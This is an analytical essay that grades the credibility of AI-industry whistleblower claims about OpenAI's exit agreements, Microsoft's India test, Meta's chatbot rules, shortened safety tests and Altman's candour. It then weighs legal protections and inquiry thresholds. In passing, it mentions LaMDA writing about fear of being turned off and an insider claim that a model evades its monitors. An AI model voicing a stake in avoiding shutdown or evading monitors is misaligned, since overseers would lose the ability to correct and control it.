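On May 17, 2024, the news site Vox reported that OpenAI made departing employees promise never to criticise it. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Vox's reporter wrote that she had seen the agreement. Christian writes in *OpenAI Employees Forced to Sign NDA Preventing Them From Ever Criticizing Company* that Daniel Kokotajlo had publicly confirmed that he gave up his equity to leave without signing.

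A fair grade that day was F2. A reporter had read the document, and Kokotajlo's account matched it. But readers couldn't tell whether Kokotajlo had given Vox the document, so they may have had only one source.

OpenAI replied that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. When Vox asked whether this was a new policy, the company said only that the statement "reflects reality". Vox had reported a threat, and OpenAI denied carrying it out, so both could be right.

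The next day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the exit documents had contained the provision, which raised the claim to F1. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that on May 23 the company apologised and released most former employees from their non-disparagement promise. OpenAI also told them that it had not cancelled any vested equity, whether or not they had signed. Kokotajlo therefore seems to have kept a stake that he sincerely expected to lose.

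Altman's written claim that he hadn't known about the provision is harder to check. Business Insider's *Despite recent apologies and reassurances, documents leaked to Vox show OpenAI pressured* (2024) describes a document from April 2023, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI broad power to take back equity. Chief executives sign many papers they haven't read closely, so the signature shows only that he had the chance to know. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that his team had noticed the wording about a month earlier, so someone at OpenAI knew about the provision before the company sent Vox its first reply.

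In a 2025 court filing, the former OpenAI researcher Todor Markov declared that Altman had lied to employees about how much he knew (Fortune, 2025). The claim that Altman knew still deserves only a 3 for credibility, because Markov had by then joined Anthropic, a competitor, and may have been relying on the documents Vox published.

### The Bing test in India

Kokotajlo made a second claim in the *New York Times* on June 4, 2024. He told Roose (2024) that Microsoft had tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India in 2022, and that some OpenAI employees believed it contained an unreleased version of GPT-4. He had heard that Microsoft did this without approval from the deployment safety board, a joint Microsoft-OpenAI body that was supposed to review new models before release.

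The test was already public. Semafor reported in February 2023 that during testing in India the chatbot had told a user she was "irrelevant and doomed", and Fortune (2023) described the same exchange. Only the model's identity and the missing approval were new. Kokotajlo's information was second-hand but plausible and consistent with the earlier reports, so F3 was a fair grade.

Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, said the tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. The NZ Herald reprinted an early version of the story, which contains this denial and no correction. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* warned readers not to expect "jaw-dropping allegations" and noted that Microsoft denied Kokotajlo's only specific complaint.

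Shaw then reversed the denial. "After more research", he said, Microsoft had found that Bing ran a small test including results from an early version of the model that became GPT-4. The safety board had not reviewed the test beforehand but approved it later. Both parts of the claim therefore became F1.

Later accounts confuse the date of Microsoft's confirmation. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* says Microsoft confirmed the test after a *New Yorker* investigation in April 2026, but the amended *Times* story was already circulating in June 2024. A reader who trusted the later date might think Microsoft had confirmed the claim twice.

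Shaw's denial looked strong because it was specific and came from a company that had the records. His explanation suggests he answered before anyone had searched those records properly. He was more likely mistaken than lying, since many people at OpenAI could have contradicted him.

The confirmation does not show that the test was dangerous. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified in May 2026 that the model did not present a huge risk, but that the company needed to set strong precedents for more powerful ones, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*. Elon Musk's lawyers had called her as a witness against OpenAI, so her remark about the risk is more believable than if OpenAI had called her.

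### Kokotajlo's new letter

Kokotajlo has made two separate claims that the companies involved later confirmed. Laplace's rule gives a source with two correct reports out of two a 75% chance of being right next time. A grade of C seems fair for his reports on how OpenAI treated its staff and reviewed its models while he worked there.

Both of the insider's reports checked so far were valid, which might suggest a B for reliability, but two reports are a short record. Vox had documents for the exit agreements, so that story did not depend on him, and he heard about the Bing test only from colleagues.

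The C grade does not cover OpenAI's conduct after he left in April 2024, other companies, or his forecasts. In 2024 he gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to do anything a human can by 2027, and a 70% chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity. Even the 2027 forecast will be a poor test of his judgment, because at 50% neither outcome would count much against him.

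Microsoft's record changed as well. It now includes a false denial and a public correction, and a grader should count both.

### Meta's chatbot rules

In August 2025, Reuters reported on an internal Meta document of about 200 pages that set rules for the company's chatbots. The rules, which Meta's legal staff, engineers and chief ethicist had approved, allowed chatbots to engage children in romantic or sensual conversation. *Anonymous Sources*, a collection of cases from the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which helps insiders raise concerns, identifies the source as an anonymous Meta employee.

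The claim was graded F2 when its only support was a leaked document. Meta then confirmed that the document was real, which raised the grade to F1. Meta also removed the passages and called them errors, but that explanation is hard to reconcile with the list of people who had approved them.

Meta had little room to deny the story because Reuters could have published the pages. Meta's confirmation covers only what the rules said. An investigator would need the chat records to find out how often chatbots had such conversations with children. Forty-four state attorneys general took the story seriously enough to write to AI companies, but this adds no evidence about the chatbots' behaviour.

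### OpenAI's shorter safety tests

In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut the time for testing its main models from months to days. According to AIWI, the paper spoke to eight people familiar with the tests, including someone testing the o3 model. They also said OpenAI ran some tests on an earlier version of a model than the one it released.

F2 was a fair grade because the claim fitted what people already knew about GPT-4o, which OpenAI had launched the year before. Fortune (2024) reported that staff had only nine days to test it. TechYes' *Openai safety concerns agi* reprints an article in which one OpenAI spokesperson said the launch "didn't cut corners" and another representative acknowledged that the company had compressed the safety review.

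OpenAI's 2025 reply was also a partial confirmation. The company said automated tests and other efficiencies had reduced the time it needed, and that the versions it tested were basically identical to the ones it released. A few days later, METR said it had tested o3 for OpenAI in a relatively short time.

AIWI counts METR's statement as corroboration, but it is weaker than it looks because METR could speak only about its own access, not about the time OpenAI's staff had for testing. The newspaper's sources may also have included outside testers, so METR may have been repeating what one of its own people had already said. Still, METR spoke under its own name, and OpenAI admitted that testing had become faster. The claim that OpenAI greatly shortened its tests is now F1. The claim that they went "from months to days" stays at F2 because OpenAI has not released the schedules.

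Whether the tests became too short is a separate question. The sources said that testers of an earlier model found some dangerous capabilities only after two months. A test of a few days would probably have missed them. OpenAI could answer that automated tests now find in days what people used to find in months. Letting outside testers keep working on a model for several months after its release could settle this by showing what the short test missed.

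### Sam Altman's candour to the board

When OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023, it said only that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board cited no specific event, so nobody could have graded the accusation. OpenAI reinstated him within days. In March 2024 the company announced that an outside law firm had attributed the firing to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety, and had found that his conduct did not require his removal.

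Specific claims came out later, and they deserve different grades.

#### The release of ChatGPT

Helen Toner, one of the directors who fired Altman, said in May 2024 that the board had learned from Twitter that ChatGPT had been released. Hetzner (2024), in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, notes that her remarks could sound like sour grapes from the leader of a failed coup. Altman said he strongly disagreed with her recollection of events. A fair grade for her claim was F2.

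In Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in 2026, Shivon Zilis, another former director, testified under oath that the entire board had raised concerns about the release happening without any communication to the board. Zilis had a strong reason to help Musk. The Standard's *In OpenAI trial former technology chief says Altman sowed chaos* notes that she works for his company Neuralink and has four children with him. But Toner had made the same claim two years earlier and had no such tie to him. Both women were on the board and knew first-hand whether anyone had told them, so the claim is now F1.

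The detail about Twitter is less certain. According to Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*, Toner testified that she first heard of the release when an employee asked another director whether the board knew about it. Other directors may have seen the news on Twitter, so both accounts could be true. The credibility grade of 1 applies to the claim that the board was not given notice, not to how the directors found out.

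#### Approvals from the safety board

*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an excerpt from a book by journalist Keach Hagey, reports that Altman told the board in winter 2022 that the joint safety board had approved three changes to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one. The claim has a grade of 2, and the safety board's records could confirm or refute it.

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified about a similar incident. According to Futurism's *Under Oath*, she said Altman had told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. When a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no". AIWI's summary adds that the company lawyer denied giving this approval, but it says Altman made the statement to the board, not to Murati.

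The lawyer's denial is good evidence that no approval existed. It doesn't confirm what Altman told Murati or rule out that he had misunderstood the lawyer, so this claim also stays at 2.

#### How independent are the accusers?

Many people have called Altman dishonest. According to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026), the *New Yorker* obtained memos compiled by OpenAI staff, including co-founder Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei. The magazine described the memos as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". At the trial, Sutskever confirmed that he had written a memo in 2023 accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying".

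Both men now run competing companies, but they wrote the memos while they still worked at OpenAI, so commercial rivalry can't explain why they first complained.

However, their accounts overlap with other people's. Sutskever said in an earlier deposition that most of the screenshots in his memo came from Murati, so his memo and her testimony are partly the same evidence. Amodei's notes are more useful as corroboration because he left OpenAI in 2020 and they probably describe different events. *The OpenAI Files*, which two watchdog groups published in 2025, adds much less because media outlets had already reported much of what it contains (Nolan, 2025, *New 'OpenAI Files' report sheds light on deep leadership concerns*).

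Sutskever also signed the letter asking for Altman's return. He testified that he did so to try to save the company from destruction (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*). If that is true, he was not withdrawing the memo by signing.

#### Was the dispute about safety?

Murati testified that her issue with Altman was "Sam creating chaos", not safety. Many people had assumed that OpenAI's leaders turned against him because they feared he was building dangerous AI, and her testimony counts against this in her own case. Bensinger and Babu (2026) report that she had wanted him to remain chief executive because OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart".

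Murati now runs a competing AI company and could gain if people distrusted Altman, so the parts of her testimony that helped him deserve extra weight. Those parts don't contradict her account of the skipped review. That incident involved a safety process, but her complaint was that Altman had told her something untrue.

Other witnesses did connect the two issues. Piedmont Exedra reports that former director Tasha McCauley had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", and that she worried about the board's oversight as the stakes for AI safety rose.

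#### What the court decided

Altman rejected the testimony that portrayed him as dishonest and told the jury he believed he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". This sworn statement describes his belief about himself and does not address any of the specific claims.

The jury didn't answer them either. Associated Press' *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that jurors took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The judge accepted their finding and dismissed his claims on May 18. The court never ruled on whether Altman had lied, though the headline alone might suggest that it had cleared him. According to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*, the judge had also warned the lawyers that this was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence".

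### The letter about Q*

In November 2023, days after OpenAI's board fired Altman, Reuters reported that several researchers had written to the board about a discovery they thought could threaten humanity. Its two unnamed sources said the letter was one of several reasons for the firing. Some staff reportedly connected the discovery with a project called Q*, which could solve school-level mathematics problems. Reuters had not seen the letter, and OpenAI declined to comment. The Verge soon quoted a source who said the board had never received such a letter.

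The story contained at least four claims:

- **Q\* existed.** This was an F2 at first. Altman soon called the story an "unfortunate leak", and Reuters later reported that the project had become Strawberry, the code name for OpenAI's work on models that reason step by step. The claim is now F1.
- **Researchers sent the board a warning letter.** This was an F3 and still is. No copy appears to have become public, and the anonymous sources contradict each other.
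- **The letter helped to cause the firing.** This was also an F3. Toner has since disputed that a technical advance frightened the board, and in sworn testimony she gave other reasons. She knew what the directors had discussed, and a frightening discovery would have made their decision easier to defend, so she had little reason to hide one. The claim is now F5.
- **The discovery could threaten humanity.** This is a forecast and gets no number.

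Reuters was therefore right about an important secret project and probably wrong about its role in Altman's firing. The confirmation that Q* existed is little evidence that the letter existed.

### Blake Lemoine and the chatbot

Blake Lemoine was a Google engineer whose job included testing whether LaMDA, an unreleased chatbot, produced hateful or discriminatory language. In June 2022 he told the *Washington Post* that LaMDA was sentient, meaning it could have feelings and experiences. He published conversations in which its replies described a fear of being turned off. Google replied that its experts had reviewed his evidence and found it did not support his claim. In July, Google dismissed him for breaking confidentiality rules.

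Lemoine was a company employee with direct access to the chatbot. He apparently believed his claim sincerely, and he risked his career for it. A source descriptor would have made him look better than most insiders, but few experts accepted his claim.

The weakness in Lemoine's claim was his inference from what the chatbot wrote to its having feelings. Companies train chatbots on huge amounts of human writing, which is full of people describing their fears. A chatbot could therefore write about being afraid whether or not it felt anything, which gives the conversations a likelihood ratio close to 1. Lemoine's excellent access to what the chatbot wrote didn't give him any special knowledge of whether it had feelings.

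Blake Lemoine's report that LaMDA produced the sentences in his transcript deserved a credibility grade of 2 because it was plausible and he had published the text, although he had edited it. His claim that LaMDA was sentient deserved a 4 because it was possible but didn't follow from his evidence. It is still a 4, since scientists have no agreed test that could confirm or refute it.

### Other claims that failed or remain open

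In September 2023, an anonymous account on X claimed that OpenAI had achieved human-level AI internally. Some followers took the claim seriously because the account had seemed to know about the company's products in advance. Altman joked about the rumour, and nothing OpenAI released over the next year came close to human-level AI. The claim deserved an F5 from the start, because being right about product news is weak evidence that a source will be right about something far less likely.

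In April 2025, someone claiming to have resigned from Meta wrote on a Chinese-language forum that managers had wanted to train its Llama 4 model on the questions used to test it. A Meta executive denied this, and nobody has established who wrote the post. AIWI lists a narrower complaint from Meta engineers, that the company had submitted a specially optimised version of the model to a leaderboard when the public could not use that version. The leaderboard's operator confirmed this. The forum post still deserves only an F3, because tuning a model for a leaderboard is different from training it on the test questions.

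A more recent dispute is unresolved. On October 1, 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni denied mishandling information and wrote that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI replied that they had committed a "significant breach of trust". CNA's *OpenAI denies firing researchers over AI safety warnings* (2026) reports that the company also denied that the firings had anything to do with safety.

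Both sides could be partly right. If the researchers told outsiders about a safety problem, OpenAI could call it a leak while they considered it part of their job. The claim that OpenAI fired them for raising concerns deserves an F3, and OpenAI's claim of misconduct also deserves a 3. The researchers' messages, OpenAI's rules on sharing information, and its treatment of other employees who shared similar material would help settle both claims. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that 20 House Democrats have asked Altman to protect whistleblowers. Their letter shows political concern but doesn't explain why OpenAI fired anyone.

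### Why these cases don't give an accuracy rate

AIWI's collection seems to offer a way to check how often anonymous AI insiders are right. AIWI selected 30 anonymous cases from March 2025 to February 2026, and 16 of them concerned AI safety. Of those 16, seven involve OpenAI, six xAI, two Meta and one Anthropic. Cases usually involve anywhere from one to more than 30 insiders. AIWI notes that the 16 safety cases outnumber all the cases with named insiders it documented over nearly a decade.

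Not every source in the collection is an anonymous employee of an AI company. One case relies on a former Pentagon contracting official, and another includes named leaders of nonprofit groups. The summaries focus on what each story led to, such as a police raid or a congressional inquiry, and only three explicitly mention that the company or an outside body confirmed part of the story. In another case, nearly 20 people said officials under Musk used xAI's chatbot to monitor federal workers, and the Environmental Protection Agency denied it.

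A story can have large effects and still be wrong, as Curveball's was. AIWI wants to encourage insiders to come forward, so it has good reason to collect stories that made a difference. Like lists of famous whistleblowers, such a collection omits tips that reporters checked and rejected.

Even a complete list of published claims would not give a reliable accuracy rate, because false claims are harder to settle than true ones. There is often no document showing that something didn't happen. Suppose newspapers publish 100 claims, of which 70 are true. Leaked documents and company admissions confirm 35 of the true claims, but only 5 of the 30 false ones are ever disproved. Of the 40 settled claims, 35 are true, which gives an accuracy of 88% when the real figure is 70%.

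Settled cases could also understate insiders' accuracy. If companies released records mainly when the records cleared them, evidence might settle only 10 of the true claims and 15 of the false ones, and the apparent accuracy would be 40%. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, argues that AI companies alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. If so, outsiders can't tell whether the settled cases overstate or understate insiders' accuracy, or by how much.

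The table lists the main claims with their original and revised grades. Each letter is the insider's letter when the claim appeared.

| Claim | Fair grade at the time | Official statement | Later evidence | Revised grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's exit agreements put vested equity at risk | F2 | OpenAI had never cancelled any | Altman admitted the provision existed | F1 |
| Altman knew about the provision | F3 | He did not know | His signature on a related document | F3 |
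| Microsoft tested an early GPT-4 in India without prior approval | F3 | The tests used no OpenAI model | Microsoft reversed its denial | F1 |
| Meta's rules allowed sensual chats with children | F2 | The document was real but the passages were errors | Meta's own confirmation | F1 |
| OpenAI greatly shortened its safety tests | F2 | Automation had made testing faster | OpenAI's partial confirmation and METR's account | F1 |
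| The board had no notice of ChatGPT's release | F2 | Altman disputed Toner's recollection | Sworn testimony from two former directors | F1 |
| Altman wrongly told Murati that lawyers had cleared a model | F2 | Altman denied being dishonest | Murati's sworn testimony | F2 |
| Researchers warned OpenAI's board in a letter about Q* | F3 | No comment | No public copy | F3 |
| The letter helped to cause Altman's firing | F3 | No comment | Toner gave other reasons | F5 |
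| Google's chatbot was sentient | F4 | The evidence did not support it | No agreed test exists | F4 |
| OpenAI had human-level AI in 2023 | F5 | Altman joked about it | Much weaker products over the next year | F5 |
| OpenAI fired three researchers for raising safety concerns | F3 | They had breached the company's trust | None yet | F3 |

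## Who could grade AI insiders, and what should a grade lead to?

No existing organisation is well placed to grade both an AI insider's reliability and the credibility of what they say. The organisations that insiders trust with their names usually can't see company records, and many of those that can see the records need the company's permission to do so.

| Body | What it can check best | Can it demand company records? | Whom it answers to |
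|---|---|---|---|
| Newsroom | The insider's identity, documents and colleagues | No | Editors, owners and, if someone sues, the courts |
| Whistleblower support group | The insider's identity, documents and legal position | No | Its board and donors |
| California's Attorney General | Possible violations of state law | Yes | Voters |
| EU AI Office | Possible breaches of the EU's AI Act | Yes | The European Commission |
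| Government AI institute | What a model can do | Usually not | Ministers or cabinet secretaries |
| Outside evaluator | Whatever models, staff and data the company agrees to show | No | Its own board, within the terms it has agreed with the company |
| US intelligence agency | A source's identity and foreign ties | Only within narrow legal limits | The president, congressional committees and the courts |

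### Newsrooms and support groups

In most of the 16 anonymous AI safety cases that AIWI collected, the insiders' concerns became public mainly through the press. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, by a journalist who has worked with many whistleblowers, reports that almost all of them had tried an official channel without success before going to the press. In Beri and Baker's sample, half of the whistleblowers made their first report to someone outside the organisation, but over 80% made their last report to someone outside.

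A reporter can confirm where an insider works, read documents and talk to colleagues, but can't make a company open its test logs. Newsrooms may also have business ties to the companies they cover. The *Financial Times* agreed in 2024 to license its articles to OpenAI, and a year later it published the story about OpenAI's shorter safety tests. Such a deal doesn't necessarily stop critical coverage, but a grader should note it.

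Support groups such as AIWI offer insiders confidential advice and help them find lawyers. They could check an insider's identity and access thoroughly, because insiders have good reason to be open with them. But they exist to help insiders, so they might grade too generously, and companies might not accept their grades. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, told Transformer that one AI company had sent the group a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign to get companies to publish their whistleblowing policies.

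A company's own reporting channel has the opposite bias. In late 2025, OpenAI's channel ran through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company against any complaint it received.

### Which insiders the law protects

Regulators can demand records, but insiders might not approach them without legal protection. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars the largest AI developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks. An employee with reasonable cause to believe that the company has made such a statement can report it to the state's Attorney General, and the company may not retaliate. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, employees can now correct such statements for the first time, though only in reports to the authorities.

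When nobody has broken a law, the protection covers only employees responsible for dealing with the risk of serious safety incidents. The danger must also be one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. LawAI points out that a risk of 49 deaths apparently wouldn't count. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who is eligible. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* notes that the definition leaves out contractors, consultants and external auditors.

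Suppose the engineer's company had published a safety framework that promised six weeks of testing. Cutting the test to two weeks would break the framework and therefore the law, so she could report it to the Attorney General whatever her job was. If the framework didn't mention the length of tests, she could report the cut only if she worked on safety and had good reason to think the short test created a catastrophic risk. In either case, SB 53 wouldn't protect her if she went to a newspaper.

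The Attorney General's office must also judge whether technical reports are true, and Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* reports that the office is hiring an AI expert. The state has some material to compare these reports with, because large developers must send California's emergency office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The statute, reproduced by Counsel Stack, also lets the two offices pass on employees' reports. But LawAI found that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to act on a danger that breaks no law. The state can fine a company at most $10,000 per violation for retaliation, which is trivial for a company with revenue above $500 million, although an employee can also sue for damages.

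*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) reports that SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, and argues that California still needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate AI. Independent experts may be hard to find. Since working on the report, one contributor has joined Anthropic, another OpenAI and a third California's emergency office.

Federal law mostly protects private-sector employees only when they report particular kinds of wrongdoing. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) find it unclear whether the law would have protected a hypothetical OpenAI employee who foresaw the attack on Hugging Face and warned the government.

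Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would cover warnings of a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody had broken a law. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical rules as an amendment to the annual defence bill, and extended them to contractors. Both measures were still proposals in August.

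Some insiders can already report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that polices what companies tell investors. An Anthropic employee could do so if they thought the company's securities filings hid a danger. The SEC can pay a whistleblower 10% to 30% of the money it collects when the penalties exceed $1 million. However, Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), a law firm's advice to companies, notes that awards fell steeply to $60 million in the 2025 financial year. Rewards can also attract weak claims, and the SEC complained that year about frivolous applications for awards.

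In the European Union, insiders can report breaches of the AI Act through a secure online tool that the AI Office launched in November 2025. A 2019 EU directive protects people who report breaches of EU law, but it would probably do little for an engineer at an American company in San Francisco.

### Institutes and evaluators

Government AI institutes test models, so they could check an insider's claim that a model evades its monitors. But they don't normally vet people, and they usually depend on companies to provide the models. The American institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has also lost influence within the government. Axios' *AI+ Government* reports that an executive order in June 2026 gave it no role. The order instead told the National Security Agency (NSA), the Treasury and the government's cybersecurity agency to design classified tests of models' hacking abilities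 and a voluntary scheme for developers to share models up to 30 days before release.

Three members of Congress have drafted a bill, the SAFE AI Act, that would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, consider it the strongest of three current proposals, but point out that most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

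Private evaluators can already see a great deal when a company lets them in, as METR did at Anthropic. More are on the way. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to hire external safety auditors by December 31. The agreement is voluntary and sets no date for finishing the audits. An auditor may hesitate to confirm an accusation against a company that pays its fees, and SB 53 wouldn't protect an external auditor who reported a danger to the state. The work is also technically hard, because AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, according to Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

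### Intelligence agencies

Intelligence agencies have the most practice at vetting sources, and the official who oversees the American ones now has a large role in AI policy. In October 2026, President Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that it will coordinate federal work on AI and answer to Trump and his chief of staff. DiMolfetta's *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (2026) describes the job as leading broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy. Clayton's office also publishes ICD 203 and ICD 206, the American rules for describing sources.

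His appointment doesn't by itself give intelligence agencies new powers over AI employees. The National Security Act of 1947 denies the CIA police powers, subpoena powers and any internal security role. Executive Order 12333, issued in 1981, lets agencies collect information about "United States persons" only for listed purposes and under procedures the Attorney General has approved. The term covers citizens, permanent residents and most companies incorporated in the United States, so it would usually include both the engineer and her employer. Agencies other than the FBI may not collect foreign intelligence inside the country to learn about the domestic activities of United States persons. The government generally needs an order from a special court to wiretap an American for intelligence purposes, and must show probable cause that the target is an agent of a foreign power.

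Agencies can still use public information and information people agree to give about themselves, so an insider could volunteer to talk to them. The FBI, which is both a police force and an intelligence agency, can investigate when it suspects a crime or foreign espionage. A president can also rewrite an executive order, though not a law passed by Congress.

Even keeping a file of grades could be unlawful. The Privacy Act of 1974 generally forbids federal agencies to keep records of how citizens and permanent residents use their First Amendment rights, with exceptions such as authorised law enforcement. A list of reliability grades for people who have publicly criticised AI companies might well break this rule. There is good reason for caution, since the CIA kept files on about 7,200 Americans during an operation that targeted the movement against the Vietnam War.

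The task force would also be an awkward judge of AI insiders. One of its aims is to keep the United States ahead in AI, and one of its vice chairs, Emil Michael, dismissed Coxon's warning as a "doom loop". The NSA could help more safely by testing whether a model can do what an insider describes, which doesn't require investigating anyone.

### How vetting can expose a source

Details that prove an insider's access give readers more reason to trust the insider, but they also put the insider in more danger by helping the company identify them. If a news story about a company with 5,000 employees says only that its source works there, the source could be any of them. If it says the source saw the test calendar, perhaps 40 people fit the description. If it adds that the source was in the meeting where managers shortened the test, perhaps four do.

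Reality Winner, an NSA contractor, sent a secret report to the news site The Intercept in 2017. The site gave the government a copy while checking whether the report was real. According to an FBI affidavit, creases in the copy suggested that someone had printed the report and carried it out by hand. Six people had printed it, and only Winner had emailed the site from her work computer. A judge sentenced her to more than five years in prison.

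AI can make this kind of search much faster. AIWI summarises a February 2026 story in The Information about OpenAI's search for the source of a leak. The company's security team reportedly built a custom version of ChatGPT with access to internal Slack messages, emails and documents. The team gave it news articles, and it compared them with the internal material to identify employees who had had access to the leaked information. The story relies mainly on one anonymous person, so its grade can't be better than F2 on that evidence.

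Such a search could also harm employees who leaked nothing. Suppose one of the 5,000 employees is the source, and the search has a 90% chance of flagging that person and a 1% chance of flagging each of the others. It would flag about 50 innocent people, so each flagged employee would have less than a 2% chance of being the source. Insiders who know about the tool will leave out identifying details, which makes honest reports look as vague as invented ones.

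A go-between can reduce the conflict between vetting insiders and keeping them anonymous. Beri and Baker recommend that AI whistleblowers be able to report anonymously through a lawyer or an online platform. A lawyer could examine the insider's contract and documents, then pass on only a broad description such as "employee with first-hand access to test planning". A regulator or evaluator could then grade the claim without knowing the insider's name. Since the lawyer works for the insider, the description should include the checks the lawyer made, not just the lawyer's assurance that the client is reliable.

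The regulator can also disguise the reason for its questions by asking several companies for all their test schedules from the past year. If it asks for only one calendar from one week in March, the company will know that somebody has talked about that calendar. The broader request reveals much less, though the replies take more work to read.

### When a grade justifies action

How likely a claim must be to justify an action depends on what the action costs and what it could prevent. Suppose an inquiry costs 1 and could prevent a loss of 100. If the claim has a 2% chance of being true, the inquiry prevents an average loss of 2, twice its cost. By this simple calculation, an inquiry is worthwhile whenever the probability is above 1%. Shutting down the model to prevent the same loss might cost 20, so it would make sense only above 20%, and the 2% claim would justify only an inquiry.

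A fuller calculation includes the inquiry's mistakes. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 claims like this one, 20 are true. A careful inquiry supports 18 of the true claims and 10 of the false ones, while a careless inquiry supports the same 18 true claims but 39 false ones. The table assumes that the company shuts down the model whenever an inquiry supports a claim, and that a shutdown always prevents the loss.

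| Response to the 1,000 claims | Cost of inquiries | Cost of shutdowns | Losses not averted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore them all | 0 | 0 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Shut down after every claim | 0 | 20,000 | 0 | 20,000 |
| Hold a careful inquiry first | 1,000 | 560 | 200 | 1,760 |
| Hold a careless inquiry first | 1,000 | 1,140 | 200 | 2,340 |

A careful inquiry into insiders' claims takes fewer resources than any other response. Because a careless inquiry is worse than doing nothing, regulators have a strong reason to hire technical experts before they start investigating.

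An F3 report is usually more than enough to justify an inquiry. Samet's captains all thought a "possibly true" report was at least 40% likely to be true, and even at 5% an inquiry is worthwhile if the possible loss is 100 times the cost of looking. An official who receives an F3 report about a shortened test should therefore request the calendar and the logs without waiting for the source to build a better record, because most insiders never will.

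Debevoise, a law firm that advises companies, also recommends a low threshold. It tells them to take even vague or inflammatory complaints seriously, because one legitimate concern in an otherwise baseless complaint can cause legal trouble if nobody investigates it properly.

Anyone can abuse this calculation by claiming that the possible loss is enormous, which makes an inquiry look worthwhile. A grader can guard against this by first asking whether the claim includes a fact that an inquiry could check. Coxon's accusation of irresponsibility includes no such fact, however great the loss he fears.

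An office with enough staff for only 50 inquiries a year will also have to turn down some that would be worth their cost. It should start with the ones that prevent the most expected loss per dollar. Beri and Baker recommend funding a whistleblower office well enough to sort through its tips, partly because handling tips well encourages other insiders to come forward.

### Could officials use grades to dismiss dissent?

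Grading could give officials a neutral-looking way to ignore critics. An official who writes "F6" on a report because it is inconvenient still seems to have applied a technical standard. Transformer notes that companies already sometimes dismiss whistleblowers as disgruntled employees. The public can recognise that as an insult, but may mistake a code for an expert finding. F is especially easy to misuse because it looks like a failing mark.

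Defenders of grading can reply that officials already dismiss insiders without it, and an official who never calls back gives no reason that the insider could dispute. Written criteria give the insider something to challenge. If an official marks a claim 5 because the source is "disgruntled", the insider can point out that the number doesn't depend on motive and that a 5 requires contradicting evidence.

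This reply works only if someone outside the office can see the reasons. The California Legislature exempted covered employees' reports from the state's public records law, which helps protect insiders' identities but may also hide how the state handles the reports. According to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, the Attorney General must begin publishing annual summaries of whistleblower reports by January 1, 2027. The summaries would be much more useful if they gave the number of reports the office closed without requesting any documents.

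Written criteria also don't guarantee that graders will follow them, as the 1968 exercises showed.

An office could make its grades easier to challenge by sending the insider each grade and the reasons for it. SB 53 already requires large developers to send monthly updates to employees who use their internal channels, and a government office could do the same. It could also forbid officials to close a case based on a grade alone. Anyone who closed an F3 report would have to record which documents they had requested, or why no document could settle the claim.
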